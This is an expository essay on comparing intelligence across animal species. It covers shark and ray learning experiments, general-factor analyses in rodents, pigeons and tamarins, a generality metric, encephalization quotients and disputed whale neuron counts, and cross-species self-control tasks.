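*Elasmobranch cognitive ability* (2014) notes that until recently there were few experiments on learning in sharks and rays, and most were old and tested whether the animals could tell visual signals apart for food. In 1959, the zoologist Eugenie Clark reported that two lemon sharks had learned to press a target to get food some distance away, and still did so after ten weeks without practice. In 1967, Lester Aronson and colleagues taught young nurse sharks to tell light from dark. Lemon sharks can also learn to close a protective eyelid at a signal. In one experiment they responded more than 95 per cent of the time by the second half of the first session, and the results were largely similar to those from rabbits.

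In *Something worth remembering*, Fuss and Schluessel (2014) retested young grey bamboo sharks that had learned to distinguish squares, triangles, lines and optical illusions. According to Gizmodo's *Sharks Can Remember What They've Learned for a Year*, the sharks still remembered what they had learned 50 weeks later, when the experiment ended, but catsharks that had learned to associate an electric signal with food had forgotten it after three weeks. The signals and training were different, so this does not show that bamboo sharks have better memories in general.

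Scores also vary widely within a species. *Acoustic discrimination in the grey bamboo shark Chiloscyllium griseum* reports that three bamboo sharks took 39 to 46 sessions to learn a task with sounds, compared with 10 to 30 sessions for visual tasks in earlier experiments. The gap may be due to the sense involved or to the format of the task, which also differed. In Port Jackson sharks, the temperature before hatching also seems to matter. Researchers trained these sharks to tell three dots from six, and 60 per cent of those from eggs kept three degrees warmer than normal learned the task, compared with 33 per cent of the others. However, fewer embryos survived in the warmer water, so the survivors may have been unusually robust.

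Bitterman's reversal test gives mixed results in sharks and rays. Seven ocellate river stingrays learned to choose between two shapes, and five of them managed at least one reversal, but only one kept improving over four reversals. Bamboo sharks given the same procedure needed half as many sessions for the first reversal as for the original task, and fewer still as the reversals continued, though part of this evidence is unpublished. So failure to improve is not a general feature of fish. It is also unclear whether stingrays are poor at reversals, because yellow stingrays that used the direction of a magnetic field to find food in a maze learned the reversed rule faster than the original one. The two stingray experiments differed in species, sense and apparatus, and any of these could explain the difference in results.

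Guttridge, van Dijk and colleagues (2013), in *Social Learning in Juvenile Lemon Sharks, Negaprion brevirostris*, tested whether sharks learn from each other. They kept 18 young sharks in pens off the Bahamas. To get food, a shark had to swim into a marked zone, which exposed a target elsewhere in the pen, and then touch the target. Five sharks each spent 20 trials with a trained partner, and five others with an untrained one.

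When tested alone, sharks from the first group completed 140 of 150 trials and sharks from the second completed 110 of 150. The first group also touched the target significantly more often, but was not significantly faster. In this phase, Guttridge and colleagues made the task easier by placing food in front of the target as soon as it appeared, so sharks in both groups could learn for themselves. They acknowledge that this makes the result hard to interpret. *Social learning in solitary juvenile sharks* adds support from Port Jackson sharks, which do not live in groups when young. More of them learned a route to food with a trained partner than with an untrained one or alone.

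The most surprising result is that some stingrays and cichlids learned to add and subtract one. Schluessel, Kreuter and colleagues (2022), in *Cichlids and stingrays can add and subtract ‘one’ in the number space*, showed fish a card or slide with up to five symbols, removed it, and then offered a choice of two others. If the symbols were blue, the correct choice had one more symbol, and if they were yellow, one fewer. Four of eight stingrays learned the rule, but one of the four could not keep up its performance and took no further part. All six cichlids that took part in the training learned it.

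The fish then faced three, a starting number they had not met in training. In one test, both options were larger than three or both were smaller, so a fish that chose the larger number for blue and the smaller for yellow would have been wrong. In the following table, chance is 50 per cent.

| Measure | Cichlids | Stingrays |
|---|---|---|
| Average sessions to learn the rule | 28 | 68 |
| 3 + 1: four or two? | 83% correct | 97% correct |
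| 3 − 1: two or four? | 68% correct | 90% correct |
| 3 + 1: four or five? | 70% correct | 90% correct |
| 3 − 1: two or one? | 66% correct | 87% correct |

The results rule out memorized answers, but not every simpler explanation. A fish that looked for "more" or "fewer" and then chose the option closest to the original would also pick four over five and two over one. The cichlids learned faster and the stingrays were more accurate, but neither difference means much. Most of the cichlids had taken part in earlier experiments, while the stingrays were new to testing, and the stingrays' accuracy comes from the three best learners out of eight.

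Brown and Schluessel conclude that sharks and rays are cognitively on a par with most other vertebrates, including mammals and birds. The samples are too small to show this. If four of eight stingrays learn a task, the proportion of all such stingrays that could learn it may plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 84 per cent. Groups of this size would reveal only very large differences between species, so finding no difference is weak evidence of equality. The experiments also cover only a handful of the roughly 1,200 species of sharks and their relatives.

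The successes do show that some sharks and rays have abilities that many people would not have expected. The evidence for a deficit is no stronger. Malyukova, Rakich and Kovachevich (1983), in *Conditioned motor reactions in free-moving elasmobranchs and bony fishes*, used food to train two species of shark and a mullet to tell light from darkness, and judged the sharks' nervous activity "lower and more primitive". But the sharks and the mullet also differed in their feeding behaviour, the kind of contextual variable that Macphail had in mind.

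### Pigeons, monkeys and the 2020 review

Other animals provide a better test of how much contextual variables can explain. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) reviews experiments on apes, monkeys, rats and birds. In one common task, an animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and then has to choose the matching shape from two options. If it still chooses correctly with new stimuli, it may have learned the general idea of "same". Monkeys and chimpanzees passed this test, but for decades pigeons failed it or gave results that were open to other explanations.

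In 1997, Anthony Wright found that pigeons that had to peck the sample 20 times before the options appeared did as well with new stimuli as with old ones, while those that pecked once or not at all failed with new stimuli. Colombo and colleagues later found that pigeons also needed three training stimuli instead of two. Two stimuli produce only four possible displays, which a pigeon can memorize, but three produce twelve. With both changes, pigeons did about as well as monkeys.

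The same thing happened with ordered lists. Monkeys and pigeons can both learn to press or peck five items in a fixed order. When shown only two of the items, monkeys usually chose the right order, but pigeons did no better than chance unless the pair included the first or last item. This seemed to show that only monkeys form a mental picture of the list. Colombo and Scarf suspected that the sudden change of test had confused the birds, so they taught four pigeons a four-item list and mixed pairs of the two middle items in with normal trials. All four birds did very well on these pairs.

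Colombo and Scarf conclude that Macphail was right that intelligence does not differ in kind, at least between birds and monkeys, but wrong that it does not differ in degree. Monkeys and chimpanzees learn many tasks more easily than pigeons and apply what they learn more widely. Pigeons often need conditions tailored to them, and Colombo and Scarf suggest that species differ in intelligence mainly in how much tailoring they need.

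This idea has some appeal, since an animal that succeeds only in a narrow range of conditions is less flexible. But the amount of tailoring depends on the procedure researchers start with. If they had started with one designed for pigeons, they might have had to adjust it for monkeys instead. The review also leaves out fish, so it does not settle Bitterman's comparisons or show where sharks belong.

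*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) rejects the hypothesis more firmly, arguing that research on birds shows that intelligence varies between species and involves more than association. *Arthropod Intelligence* mentions a difference between primates and pigeons that might count against it. Primates learn to sort images faster when they need to attend to only one feature, but pigeons do not.

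### Can the hypothesis be refuted?

No experiment can refute the claim about differences in kind outright. Macphail himself noted that there is no finite list of contextual variables, so a defender can always suggest another. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, which is sympathetic to the hypothesis, accepts that it may be impossible to disprove for this reason.

The claim can still become implausible, because the more conditions researchers try, the harder it is to believe that they have merely missed the right one. Bitterman required an effect to appear in one species under a wide range of conditions and to be absent in another under an equally wide range. Random matching by goldfish but not by rats came closer to this standard than most results, though goldfish do not always match either. The pigeons' long record of failure on the matching task shows how easily researchers can give up too soon.

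The claim about differences in degree has a different weakness. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow objected in 1987 that nobody can say whether animals differ in how much intelligence they have until researchers agree on a definition that lets them measure it. Differences in speed or accuracy are easy to find, but they can point in opposite directions, as they did for the cichlids and stingrays. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by comparing individuals of one species, which have much the same senses and bodies and can all use the same apparatus.

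## Rats: a general factor within one species

Rats of the same strain learn at different speeds even when they share a cage, a diet and an apparatus. In humans, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This pattern is the basis for the general factor, *g*, which the psychologist Charles Spearman described in 1904. If rats show the same pattern, one number could describe a rat's ability relative to the rest of its colony, and a single scale would work at least within a species.

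### How to extract a general factor

Researchers start with a test battery, a fixed set of tasks that every subject takes. Suppose a group of rats learns a maze, learns to tell two smells apart and learns to avoid a dangerous place. The three scores have different units, so the researchers convert each one into the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average. They then calculate how strongly each pair of tasks correlates, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Suppose every pair correlates at 0.4:

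| | Maze | Smells | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Smells | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Avoidance | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each converted score has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. The first factor is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of this variance as possible. Here the three tasks get equal weights, and the factor's variance is the sum of the nine entries in the correlation matrix divided by the number of tasks, or 5.4 / 3 = 1.8, which is 60 per cent of the total. A rat that is 1 standard deviation above average in the maze, 0.5 above on smells and 0.3 below on avoidance has a sum of 1.2. Such sums have a standard deviation of about 2.3, so the rat's factor score is about 0.5.

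The figure of 60 per cent sounds more impressive than it is. If the tasks did not correlate at all, the first factor would still capture a third of the variance, because it could simply copy one task. For *k* tasks that all correlate at *r*, the share is:

share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

Strictly speaking, this is the share of variance explained by the first principal component, the figure most animal studies report. As van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) explain in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, factor analysis counts only the variance that tasks have in common. It would give 40 per cent in the example, and zero if the tasks were uncorrelated.

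The first component's share of the variance also does not show whether the factor is general. If the maze and smell tasks correlated at 0.7 with each other but only at 0.2 with avoidance, the first component would still account for exactly 60 per cent. Its correlations with the tasks, called loadings, would be 0.89 for maze and smell and 0.45 for avoidance, instead of 0.77 for each, so the factor would mostly reflect the maze and smell tasks.

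### Mice and rats

In 1993, Britt Anderson reported a general factor in Long-Evans rats, a common laboratory strain, and found that it correlated with brain weight. Most of the later evidence comes from mice. Matzel, Wass and Kolata (2011), in *Individual Differences in Animal Intelligence*, describe a battery of five tasks, including navigating, telling smells apart and learning to fear a signal. They first gave it to 56 mice from a genetically varied strain. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and the first component accounted for 38 per cent of the variance.

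*Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that the share ranged from 38 to 43 per cent across several such experiments. *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance*, which describes one of them, reports 41 to 42 per cent in each of two groups of 30 mice. In groups that small, chance alone would typically raise the share for five unrelated tasks from 20 to about 30 per cent, but a battery with 241 mice also produced a general factor. By the formula above, shares of 38 to 43 per cent imply an average correlation between tasks of at most about 0.23 to 0.29. In people, *g* accounts for about half the variance in batteries of 11 to 17 tests, which requires an average correlation of nearly 0.5.

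Comparing individuals of one species does not remove every contextual variable. A bold or calm mouse might do better on every task without being a better learner. Matzel and colleagues therefore took 31 measures of fitness, senses, movement, fear and stress. Balance, running speed, fear and sensitivity to pain had little to do with learning, but mice that explored more learned faster. To test whether exploration caused the faster learning, Matzel's group made mice more exploratory, first with an anti-anxiety drug and later with 12 days of exposure to new environments. Neither treatment improved their learning. Matzel and colleagues think that fast learners start exploring a new place sooner because they get used to it sooner.

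Without such checks, the largest component in a battery may have nothing to do with intelligence. In *Individual Differences in Male Rats in a Behavioral Test Battery*, Feyissa, Aher and colleagues (2017) tested 162 rats for anxiety, activity, motor ability, depression-like behaviour and spatial memory. The first component reflected how active the rats were, and memory formed a separate component. But only one of the tests was cognitive, so the battery could not have revealed a *g*.

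Even batteries with several cognitive tests do not always produce a general factor. In *Lack of general learning ability factor in a rat test battery*, Kassai, Ernyey and colleagues (2022) gave 72 rats of two strains six cognitive tests. In one, two rats had to poke their noses into holes at opposite ends of a box within a second of each other. In another, a rat had to remember that a platform was in one place in the morning and another in the afternoon. Measures often correlated within a test, but not between different cognitive tests. Kassai and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found no general factor, one in mice and one in another strain of rat.

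This result is weaker than it looks. Kassai and colleagues analysed the strains separately, and with 36 animals a correlation must exceed about 0.33 to be statistically significant. The strict correction they applied raised that threshold further, so most correlations as low as those in the mouse batteries would not have reached significance. The rats also took some of the tests at very different ages, which could have hidden a relationship.

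In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, a larger field study that is harder to dismiss, Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023) tested 143 wild mice in South Africa. The mice watched a moving laser dot, pulled lids off food wells, escaped from a box, learned which of its two doors was open, relearned this after the doors were switched, and went around a transparent barrier to reach food. No two tasks correlated significantly, and the first component explained only 20.4 per cent of the variance. Six unrelated measures would give about 17 per cent, or slightly more by chance. Problem-solving and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an unhelpful response, were each linked to survival, but a composite score was not.

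### Monkeys, pigeons and pheasants

The best test in monkeys found a weak *g*, even though their brains are more like ours than rats' brains are. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of 22 cotton-top tamarins on 11 tasks, all of which loaded positively on a general factor. The highest loading, 0.54, was for a task in which food appeared behind one screen five times and then behind another, so the monkey had to break the habit of reaching for the first. The lowest, 0.25, was for grabbing a swinging raisin. The factor accounts for about 13 per cent of the variance, calculated by averaging the squared loadings. When two monkeys differed on a task, the one with the higher general score did better 64.5 per cent of the time; chance would give 50 per cent.

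Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on learning pairs of pictures, adapting to reversed rewards, remembering a colour for a few seconds and reacting quickly. Across all four tasks, two components explained 36 and 32 per cent of the variance. They then left out reaction time, because they could not separate how long a pigeon took to decide from how long it took to move. The first component then explained about 45 per cent and had only positive loadings, as *g* should. However, two of its four measures came from the same memory task, and picture learning had a loading of just 0.16 at the end of training. The pigeons' ages ranged from 1 to 18 years, and older birds tended to be slower.

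Van Horik and colleagues gave 31 young pheasants nine tasks and found no significant factor in the full set. They then analysed all 84 ways of choosing six of the nine tasks, and 14 of these sets produced a significant factor that explained 28 to 35 per cent of the variance. A team that had happened to pick one of those 14 sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants.

Combining many experiments reduces the influence of any single choice. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) collected 555 correlations between cognitive abilities and found an average of 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). They call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. But they disagree with Matzel and colleagues less about the size of the effect than their wording suggests. In a battery of five tasks,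 an average correlation of 0.185 would give a first component that explains about 35 per cent of the variance, close to the figure that Matzel and colleagues call robust.

Unreliable tests could make the relationship between tests look weaker than it is. If half the variance in each of two tests is random error, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.25. The pheasants were inconsistent even on two versions of the same colour task, and some of the tamarin tasks were unreliable too. Repeating each task would show how much of the gap between animals and people is due to error, but few animal studies do this.

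Even a strong *g* need not be a single mental ability. Flaim and Blaisdell describe two rival theories of human *g*. In one, scores correlate because the tests share some of the processes they draw on, such as attention and memory. In the other, one weak process limits all the others. Arden and Zietsch (2017) argue, as their title puts it, that *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Lesion experiments on rats, which Crinella reviews in *Biological Basis of Intelligence*, offer more direct evidence about causes. Damage to most brain structures affected performance on only some of the tests, while one set of structures seemed to matter for all of them. Crinella compares this set with Spearman's *g*.

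### Why the factor does not compare species

A factor score is a position within one group. A rat with a score of 1 is one standard deviation above the average rat in the experiment, and a person with a score of 1 is one standard deviation above the average person. Zero is the group's average rather than an absence of ability, and the unit is the group's standard deviation. Rat *g* and human *g* therefore have different zeros and different units, and there is no way to convert one to the other.

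If a drug doubled every rat's score on every task, the colony would be far more capable, but the correlations between tasks and each rat's factor score would stay the same. A task that every human solves and every rat fails would not affect the general factor in either species, because scores on it don't vary within either species. Test designers usually leave such tasks out, although they would be the most useful for comparing the two species.

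The strength of the factor doesn't measure intelligence either. A share of 40 per cent in mice and 50 per cent in people describes how closely abilities go together in each population, not how high they are. The test batteries also differ. Learning which of two cues brings food loads on *g* in mice and birds, but researchers found no link between a similarly simple task and children's IQ. Harder tasks, such as learning arbitrary word pairs, are linked to IQ in people. Factors computed across species or AI models, with each species or model as a single case, avoid some of these problems but describe a different population.

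### Separating generality from capability

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, propose a measure that needs no population. They point out that *g* cannot tell us whether a particular animal is a generalist or a specialist, because it describes how a group's scores vary. They instead arrange tasks by difficulty, *h*, and record the proportion ψ(*h*) that an agent solves at each level. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the resulting curve:

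Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

Generality depends on how sharply the curve falls. A fully general agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. The spread, *S*, measures the departure from this ideal, and generality is 1/*S*:

*S* = √(2 ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* − Ψ²)

Suppose one rat solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, while another solves half the tasks at every level up to 10. Both have a capability of 5, but the first has the minimum spread, 0, and the second has a spread of 5. The second rat may be a specialist that is excellent at maze tasks and hopeless at smell tasks. An agent can also be general without being very capable, like an assistant that can do many things as long as they are simple.

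Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that one test-taker can be more general than another without being more capable. On 25 letter-series problems, one person was more general but less capable than a computer program. On a different benchmark, a group of simple learning programs matched people in capability and exceeded them in generality.

Capability has a natural zero, since an agent that solves nothing scores 0, and it would be a ratio scale if difficulty were one. But difficulty is hard to measure. If researchers squared each difficulty, the two rats would no longer be equal, because the first rat's capability would be 25 and the second's 50. If they took square roots instead, the first rat would have the higher capability. Researchers can base difficulty on the number of solvers, but that makes the measure depend on the population again. They can also base it on the task itself, for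 example on the number of steps to remember, but then they have to decide how many steps in a maze are as difficult as one smell.

### Where rats beat people, and where they decline a test

Species can be compared directly when they do the same task, and rats do not always do worse. In *More complex brains are not always better*, Vermaercke and colleagues (2014) taught rats and people to sort striped patterns that differed in the width and angle of the stripes. In one version, a single feature determined the category, and in the other, both did. People did better in the first version than in the second, whereas rats did about equally well in both. The rats outperformed the people on new patterns that required combining the features.

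Rats probably did better because they judge a new pattern by its similarity to the ones they know, while people look for a simple rule they can put into words. Looking for rules helps with many problems but hurts on this one. This result alone prevents humans from ranking above rats under the partial order described earlier, though almost any reasonable weighting of abilities would still put humans far ahead.

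In *Metacognition in the rat*, Foote and Crystal (2007) tested whether rats know when they are likely to fail. A rat heard a noise and had to classify it as short or long. A correct answer earned a large reward, and a wrong answer earned nothing. On some trials, the rat could decline the test after hearing the noise and get a small guaranteed reward instead. Rats declined most often when the noise was close to the boundary between short and long. On these difficult noises, they were also more accurate when they had chosen to take the test than when they had to take it. This looks like metacognition, or knowledge of one's own knowledge.

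Smith and colleagues showed in 2008 that a simpler mechanism could produce both results without the rat knowing anything about its own uncertainty. Suppose training gives each response a strength. The "short" response is strong for very short noises and weakens as they get longer, and the reverse holds for "long". Declining always earns a reward, so its strength is moderate and constant. For a noise near the boundary, both answers are weaker than declining, so the rat declines. Perception also varies from trial to trial, so the rat takes the test mainly when a noise happens to seem clearly short or long, and it is more accurate on those trials.

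Macphail's rule that one clear success proves an ability therefore needs care, because a success can be as ambiguous as a failure. *Underestimating the rat's intelligence* (1996) notes that rats are good at exploiting loopholes that a test's designers overlooked. Under the associative explanation, rats link declining a test to particular noises, so the explanation would be less convincing if they immediately made sensible use of the same option in an unrelated test, such as one of memory for smells.

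## Dolphins: brain size, neuron counts and behaviour

A score on a general factor compares an animal only with others in its own group, whereas brain weight can be compared across species as different as rats, sharks and humans, on a scale with a true zero. Weighing a brain also takes no cooperation from the animal, so contextual variables such as hunger and eyesight cannot distort the result. If some property of the brain tracked intelligence closely, it could provide the common unit that behavioural tests lack. Dolphins are a hard case for this idea because a bottlenose dolphin's brain is heavier than a human's, and estimates of the number of neurons in the cortex of a larger relative, the pilot whale, differ by a factor of about twelve.

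### The encephalization quotient

By brain mass alone, a cow outranks a rhesus monkey by about five to one. Part of the reason is that a bigger body has more muscle to control and more skin to monitor. Dividing brain mass by body mass corrects too much, since shrews then come out ahead of people, as Scientific American notes. The psychologist Harry Jerison looked for something in between. Jerison's encephalization quotient (EQ) is a species' actual brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for an animal of its body mass. Ballarin, Povinelli and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain of the Domestic Bos taurus*, give the formula as:

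EQ = *E* / (0.12 × *P*^(2/3))

*E* is the mass of the brain and *P* the mass of the body, both in grams. With an exponent of 2/3, expected brain mass grows in proportion to the body's surface area rather than its volume, so an animal eight times as heavy should have a brain four times as heavy. One set of figures for the bottlenose dolphin in Ballarin and colleagues' comparison gives a body mass of 206 kilograms and a brain mass of 1,759 grams. The cube root of 206,000 is about 59.1, and the square of that is about 3,490. Multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain mass of 419 grams, so the dolphin's EQ is 1,759 / 419, or 4.2.

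The table shows the same calculation for other animals, with the last column using an exponent of 3/4. The coefficient 0.12 applies only to the exponent 2/3, so the last column uses 0.0675, which keeps the expected brain mass of a one-kilogram animal at 12 grams.

| Animal | Body | Brain | EQ, exponent 2/3 | EQ, exponent 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65 kg | 1,400 g | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 206 kg | 1,759 g | 4.2 | 2.7 |
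| Domestic cattle | 597 kg | 481 g | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Rat | 0.3 kg | 2 g | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Great hammerhead shark | 149 kg | 99 g | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Greenland shark | 348 kg | 12.6 g | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Humans stay well ahead of dolphins with either exponent, but the ratio of the dolphin's EQ to the rat's falls from 11 to 6.5, and cattle and rats swap places in the ranking. Changing the constant would not affect the ratios or the ranking, because it would multiply every score by the same amount. The ranking of species by EQ therefore depends on the exponent.

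The data do not settle which exponent to use. *Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)* uses 2/3 but notes that 3/4 may fit large mammals better. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* rejects the whole method, partly because no single exponent holds across mammals, so there is no single "expected" brain size to compare with.

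Sharks fit the mammal formula especially badly. *Comparative Brain Morphology of the Greenland and Pacific Sleeper Sharks* (Yopak, McMeans and colleagues, 2019) reports an exponent of just 0.43 across 117 species of sharks and their relatives. Its fitted line predicts a brain of about 20 grams for a shark as heavy as the hammerhead in the table, or 33 grams if the calculation ignores shared ancestry. The hammerhead therefore has an EQ of 0.3 against mammals but between 3 and 5 against its own relatives. An EQ of 4 means a brain four times as heavy as that of a typical animal of the same size, so the value depends on which animals count as typical.

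Published EQs also vary with the specimens measured. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* gives humans 7.5, bottlenose dolphins 5.3 and oxen 0.5, and attributes these values to a 3/4 power law. This puts the dolphin much closer to humans than it is in the table. The masses must differ, because raising the exponent from 2/3 to 3/4 would widen the gap. With Jerison's formula and a brain of 1,759 grams, an EQ of 5.3 requires a body of about 145 kilograms instead of 206. Extra blubber therefore lowers a dolphin's EQ without reducing its intelligence.

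EQ gives some odd results among primates, whose abilities researchers know better. Gibbons and some capuchin monkeys have higher EQs than chimpanzees, and a few prosimians, the group that includes lemurs, have higher EQs than gorillas. In 2007 Deaner and colleagues found that overall brain size predicted the test performance of non-human primates better than EQ did. But absolute brain size cannot be the only factor either, because elephants and sperm whales would then rank far above people.

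### Counting neurons instead of grams

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a better guide to intelligence. Brains of equal mass can contain very different numbers of neurons. In most mammals, species with bigger brains have larger and more widely spaced neurons, but in primates neuron size and spacing hardly change. According to Scientific American, the owl monkey's brain is twice as heavy as the marmoset's and has about twice as many neurons. In rodents, a brain twice as heavy has only 60 per cent more neurons.

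Birds pack neurons even more densely. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports about 1.9 billion neurons in a blue-and-yellow macaw's pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex. A rhesus monkey has about 1.7 billion cortical neurons in a brain more than four times as heavy. Neuron counts therefore help explain how parrots and crows can rival monkeys on some tests, which brain mass and EQ explain poorly.

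Neuron counts for whales and dolphins are disputed. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) examined ten long-finned pilot whales, which belong to the dolphin family. They estimated neuron numbers by stereology, counting cells in small, randomly placed boxes within thin slices of tissue and multiplying the resulting density by the volume of the cortex. The whales had 37.2 billion cortical neurons on average, almost twice the human number by the same method, so they would be more intelligent than people if neuron counts determined intelligence.

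Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, estimated that the minke whale has 3.2 billion cortical neurons. An earlier study of the same species had used stereology and found 12.8 billion. The 2025 team used a method that Herculano-Houzel, one of its members, helped to develop. They dissected half a brain, ground the tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remained intact, stained the nuclei of neurons, counted samples of the even mixture, and doubled the result. Humans have about 16 billion cortical neurons by the same method.

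The low figure fits earlier evidence from related animals. Whales descend from even-toed hoofed mammals, and *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* used counts from living species in that group to predict low numbers in whales. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues' own formula predicts about 3 billion neurons for a pilot whale, a twelfth of what Mortensen and colleagues found.

Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues blame the high counts on poor sampling. The earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, in 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices. But if the sampling boxes were placed at random, counting 200 neurons would give a typical chance error of only about 7 per cent. Uneven density across the cortex would increase the error, but not obviously by enough to produce a fourfold difference.

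The grinding method could also have undercounted neurons, because any that the stain missed would have been counted as other cells. The two methods roughly agree on the number of other cells, but this doesn't rule out such a mistake. The cortex has 133 billion of them, so 9.6 billion misclassified neurons would add only 7 per cent. The same stain did find about as many neurons as expected in the whale's cerebellum, at the back of the brain (54 billion), which is evidence against the mistake. An older direct count in fin whales found a neuron density that would give a minke whale between 7 and 8 billion cortical neurons, roughly midway between the two results. The grinding method's low count also comes from a single animal.

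Neither team had a neuron count for the bottlenose dolphin, but Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues' formula gives about 2.3 billion neurons for a brain of 1,759 grams. The following table shows how much the ranking depends on the measure. The EQs are either published values or calculated with the exponent 2/3.

| Species | Brain mass | EQ | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.4 kg | 7.2 | 16 billion |
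| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.6 kg | 2.4 | 37 billion counted, about 3 billion predicted |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 0.6 | 3.2 or 12.8 billion |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 1.8 kg | 4.2 | about 2.3 billion predicted |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | 2.2–2.5 | 6–7 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 0.09 kg | 2.1 | 1.7 billion |

The dolphin ranks second to humans in EQ, far ahead of the chimpanzee. The low neuron estimates give it about a third as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, which is closer to the count for a rhesus monkey. Chimpanzees and rhesus monkeys have almost the same EQ, although chimpanzees have about four times as many cortical neurons.

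Even an exact count would not measure how well the neurons work together, and neurons differ between species. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that intelligence correlates tightly only with the number of cortical neurons combined with the speed of their activity. Whale neurons are far apart, so their signals travel further. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues add that a minke whale's cortical neurons have fewer branches and contact points than a giraffe's.

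### A test of brain measures against behaviour

*The evolution of self-control* (MacLean and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known attempt to find out which brain measure predicts behaviour across many species. MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks that required them to hold back an obvious but mistaken response.

In the first, the A-not-B task, an animal learns to find food under one of three cups. The experimenter then moves the food to another cup while the animal watches. An animal that still reaches for the original cup fails. In the second task, the animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then replaces the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal has to go round to the open end again instead of reaching straight for the visible food and hitting the wall.

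Absolute brain volume predicted the scores best. Correcting for body size made brain measures less useful, which counts against EQ. Among primates, species with more varied diets also scored higher, but those living in larger groups did not.

MacLean and colleagues tested few birds, and later studies that tested more have weakened the finding. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these members of the crow family do about as well as great apes on the cylinder task, and *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports good results even for a small songbird. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* concludes that absolute brain size may not be the best predictor across distantly related groups, and its title also raises the question of whether the cylinder task measures the ability poorly.

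The A-not-B task has a similar problem. Jelbert, Taylor and Gray suspected that many non-primates fail it because they are bad at following human hands. In 2016 they trained New Caledonian crows to track food that a person moved, and these crows were more likely to pass the test than crows trained on something unrelated. Part of what looked like a lack of self-control was due to inexperience with following human hands.

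It is also unclear whether the two tasks measure the same thing. Beran, in *The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015), praised the size of the study but doubted that it revealed much about the evolution of self-control. Researchers often use that term only for giving up a small reward now to get a larger one later, and neither task offers such a choice.

Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reanalysed the data and found that only anthropoids (monkeys and apes) did better than chance on the A-not-B task. The link between scores and brain size also held only in that group. On the cylinder task, the major groups did not differ significantly. Dunbar and Shultz conclude that the tasks draw on separate abilities. Some of the correlations between tasks that they use as evidence cover only four to seven species, so that part of their evidence is thin.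 But few non-primates took the A-not-B task, so the claim that brain size predicts self-control across mammals and birds rests mainly on data from monkeys and apes.

### Why are dolphin brains so large?

In 2006 the neuroscientist Paul Manger proposed that whales and dolphins evolved large brains to keep warm when the oceans cooled about 32 million years ago. Water draws heat from a body about 90 times faster than air does, by one estimate. Manger argued that these large brains have many heat-producing glia, the cells that support neurons. If he is right, brain size is a poor guide to dolphin intelligence. He also argued that dolphins show no special intelligence in their behaviour.

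Lori Marino and colleagues replied in 2007 in *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*. They defended the more common view that whales and dolphins evolved large brains to cope with complicated social lives, which require them to recognise one another, keep track of relationships and cooperate. They cited the cortex's elaborate structure and evidence of learning, communication and self-recognition.

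Some later findings, described by Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues, a team that includes Manger, support Manger. They concern uncoupling proteins, which let cells release energy as heat. In the minke whale, these proteins appear in about 56 per cent of the glia in the cortex's white matter and 36 per cent in its grey matter. Land-living relatives have the proteins too, but not specifically in their glia. All of the whale's cortical neurons also contain one such protein, compared with about 35 per cent in those relatives.

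The number of glia is weaker evidence, because Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues found that the minke whale has about as many as expected for a mammal with its brain size. The ratio of glia to neurons also does not follow the need for heat. Measured by stereology, it is 7.7 in the minke whale but 2.4 in the harbour porpoise, even though the porpoise also lives in cold water and, being much smaller, loses heat faster for its size.

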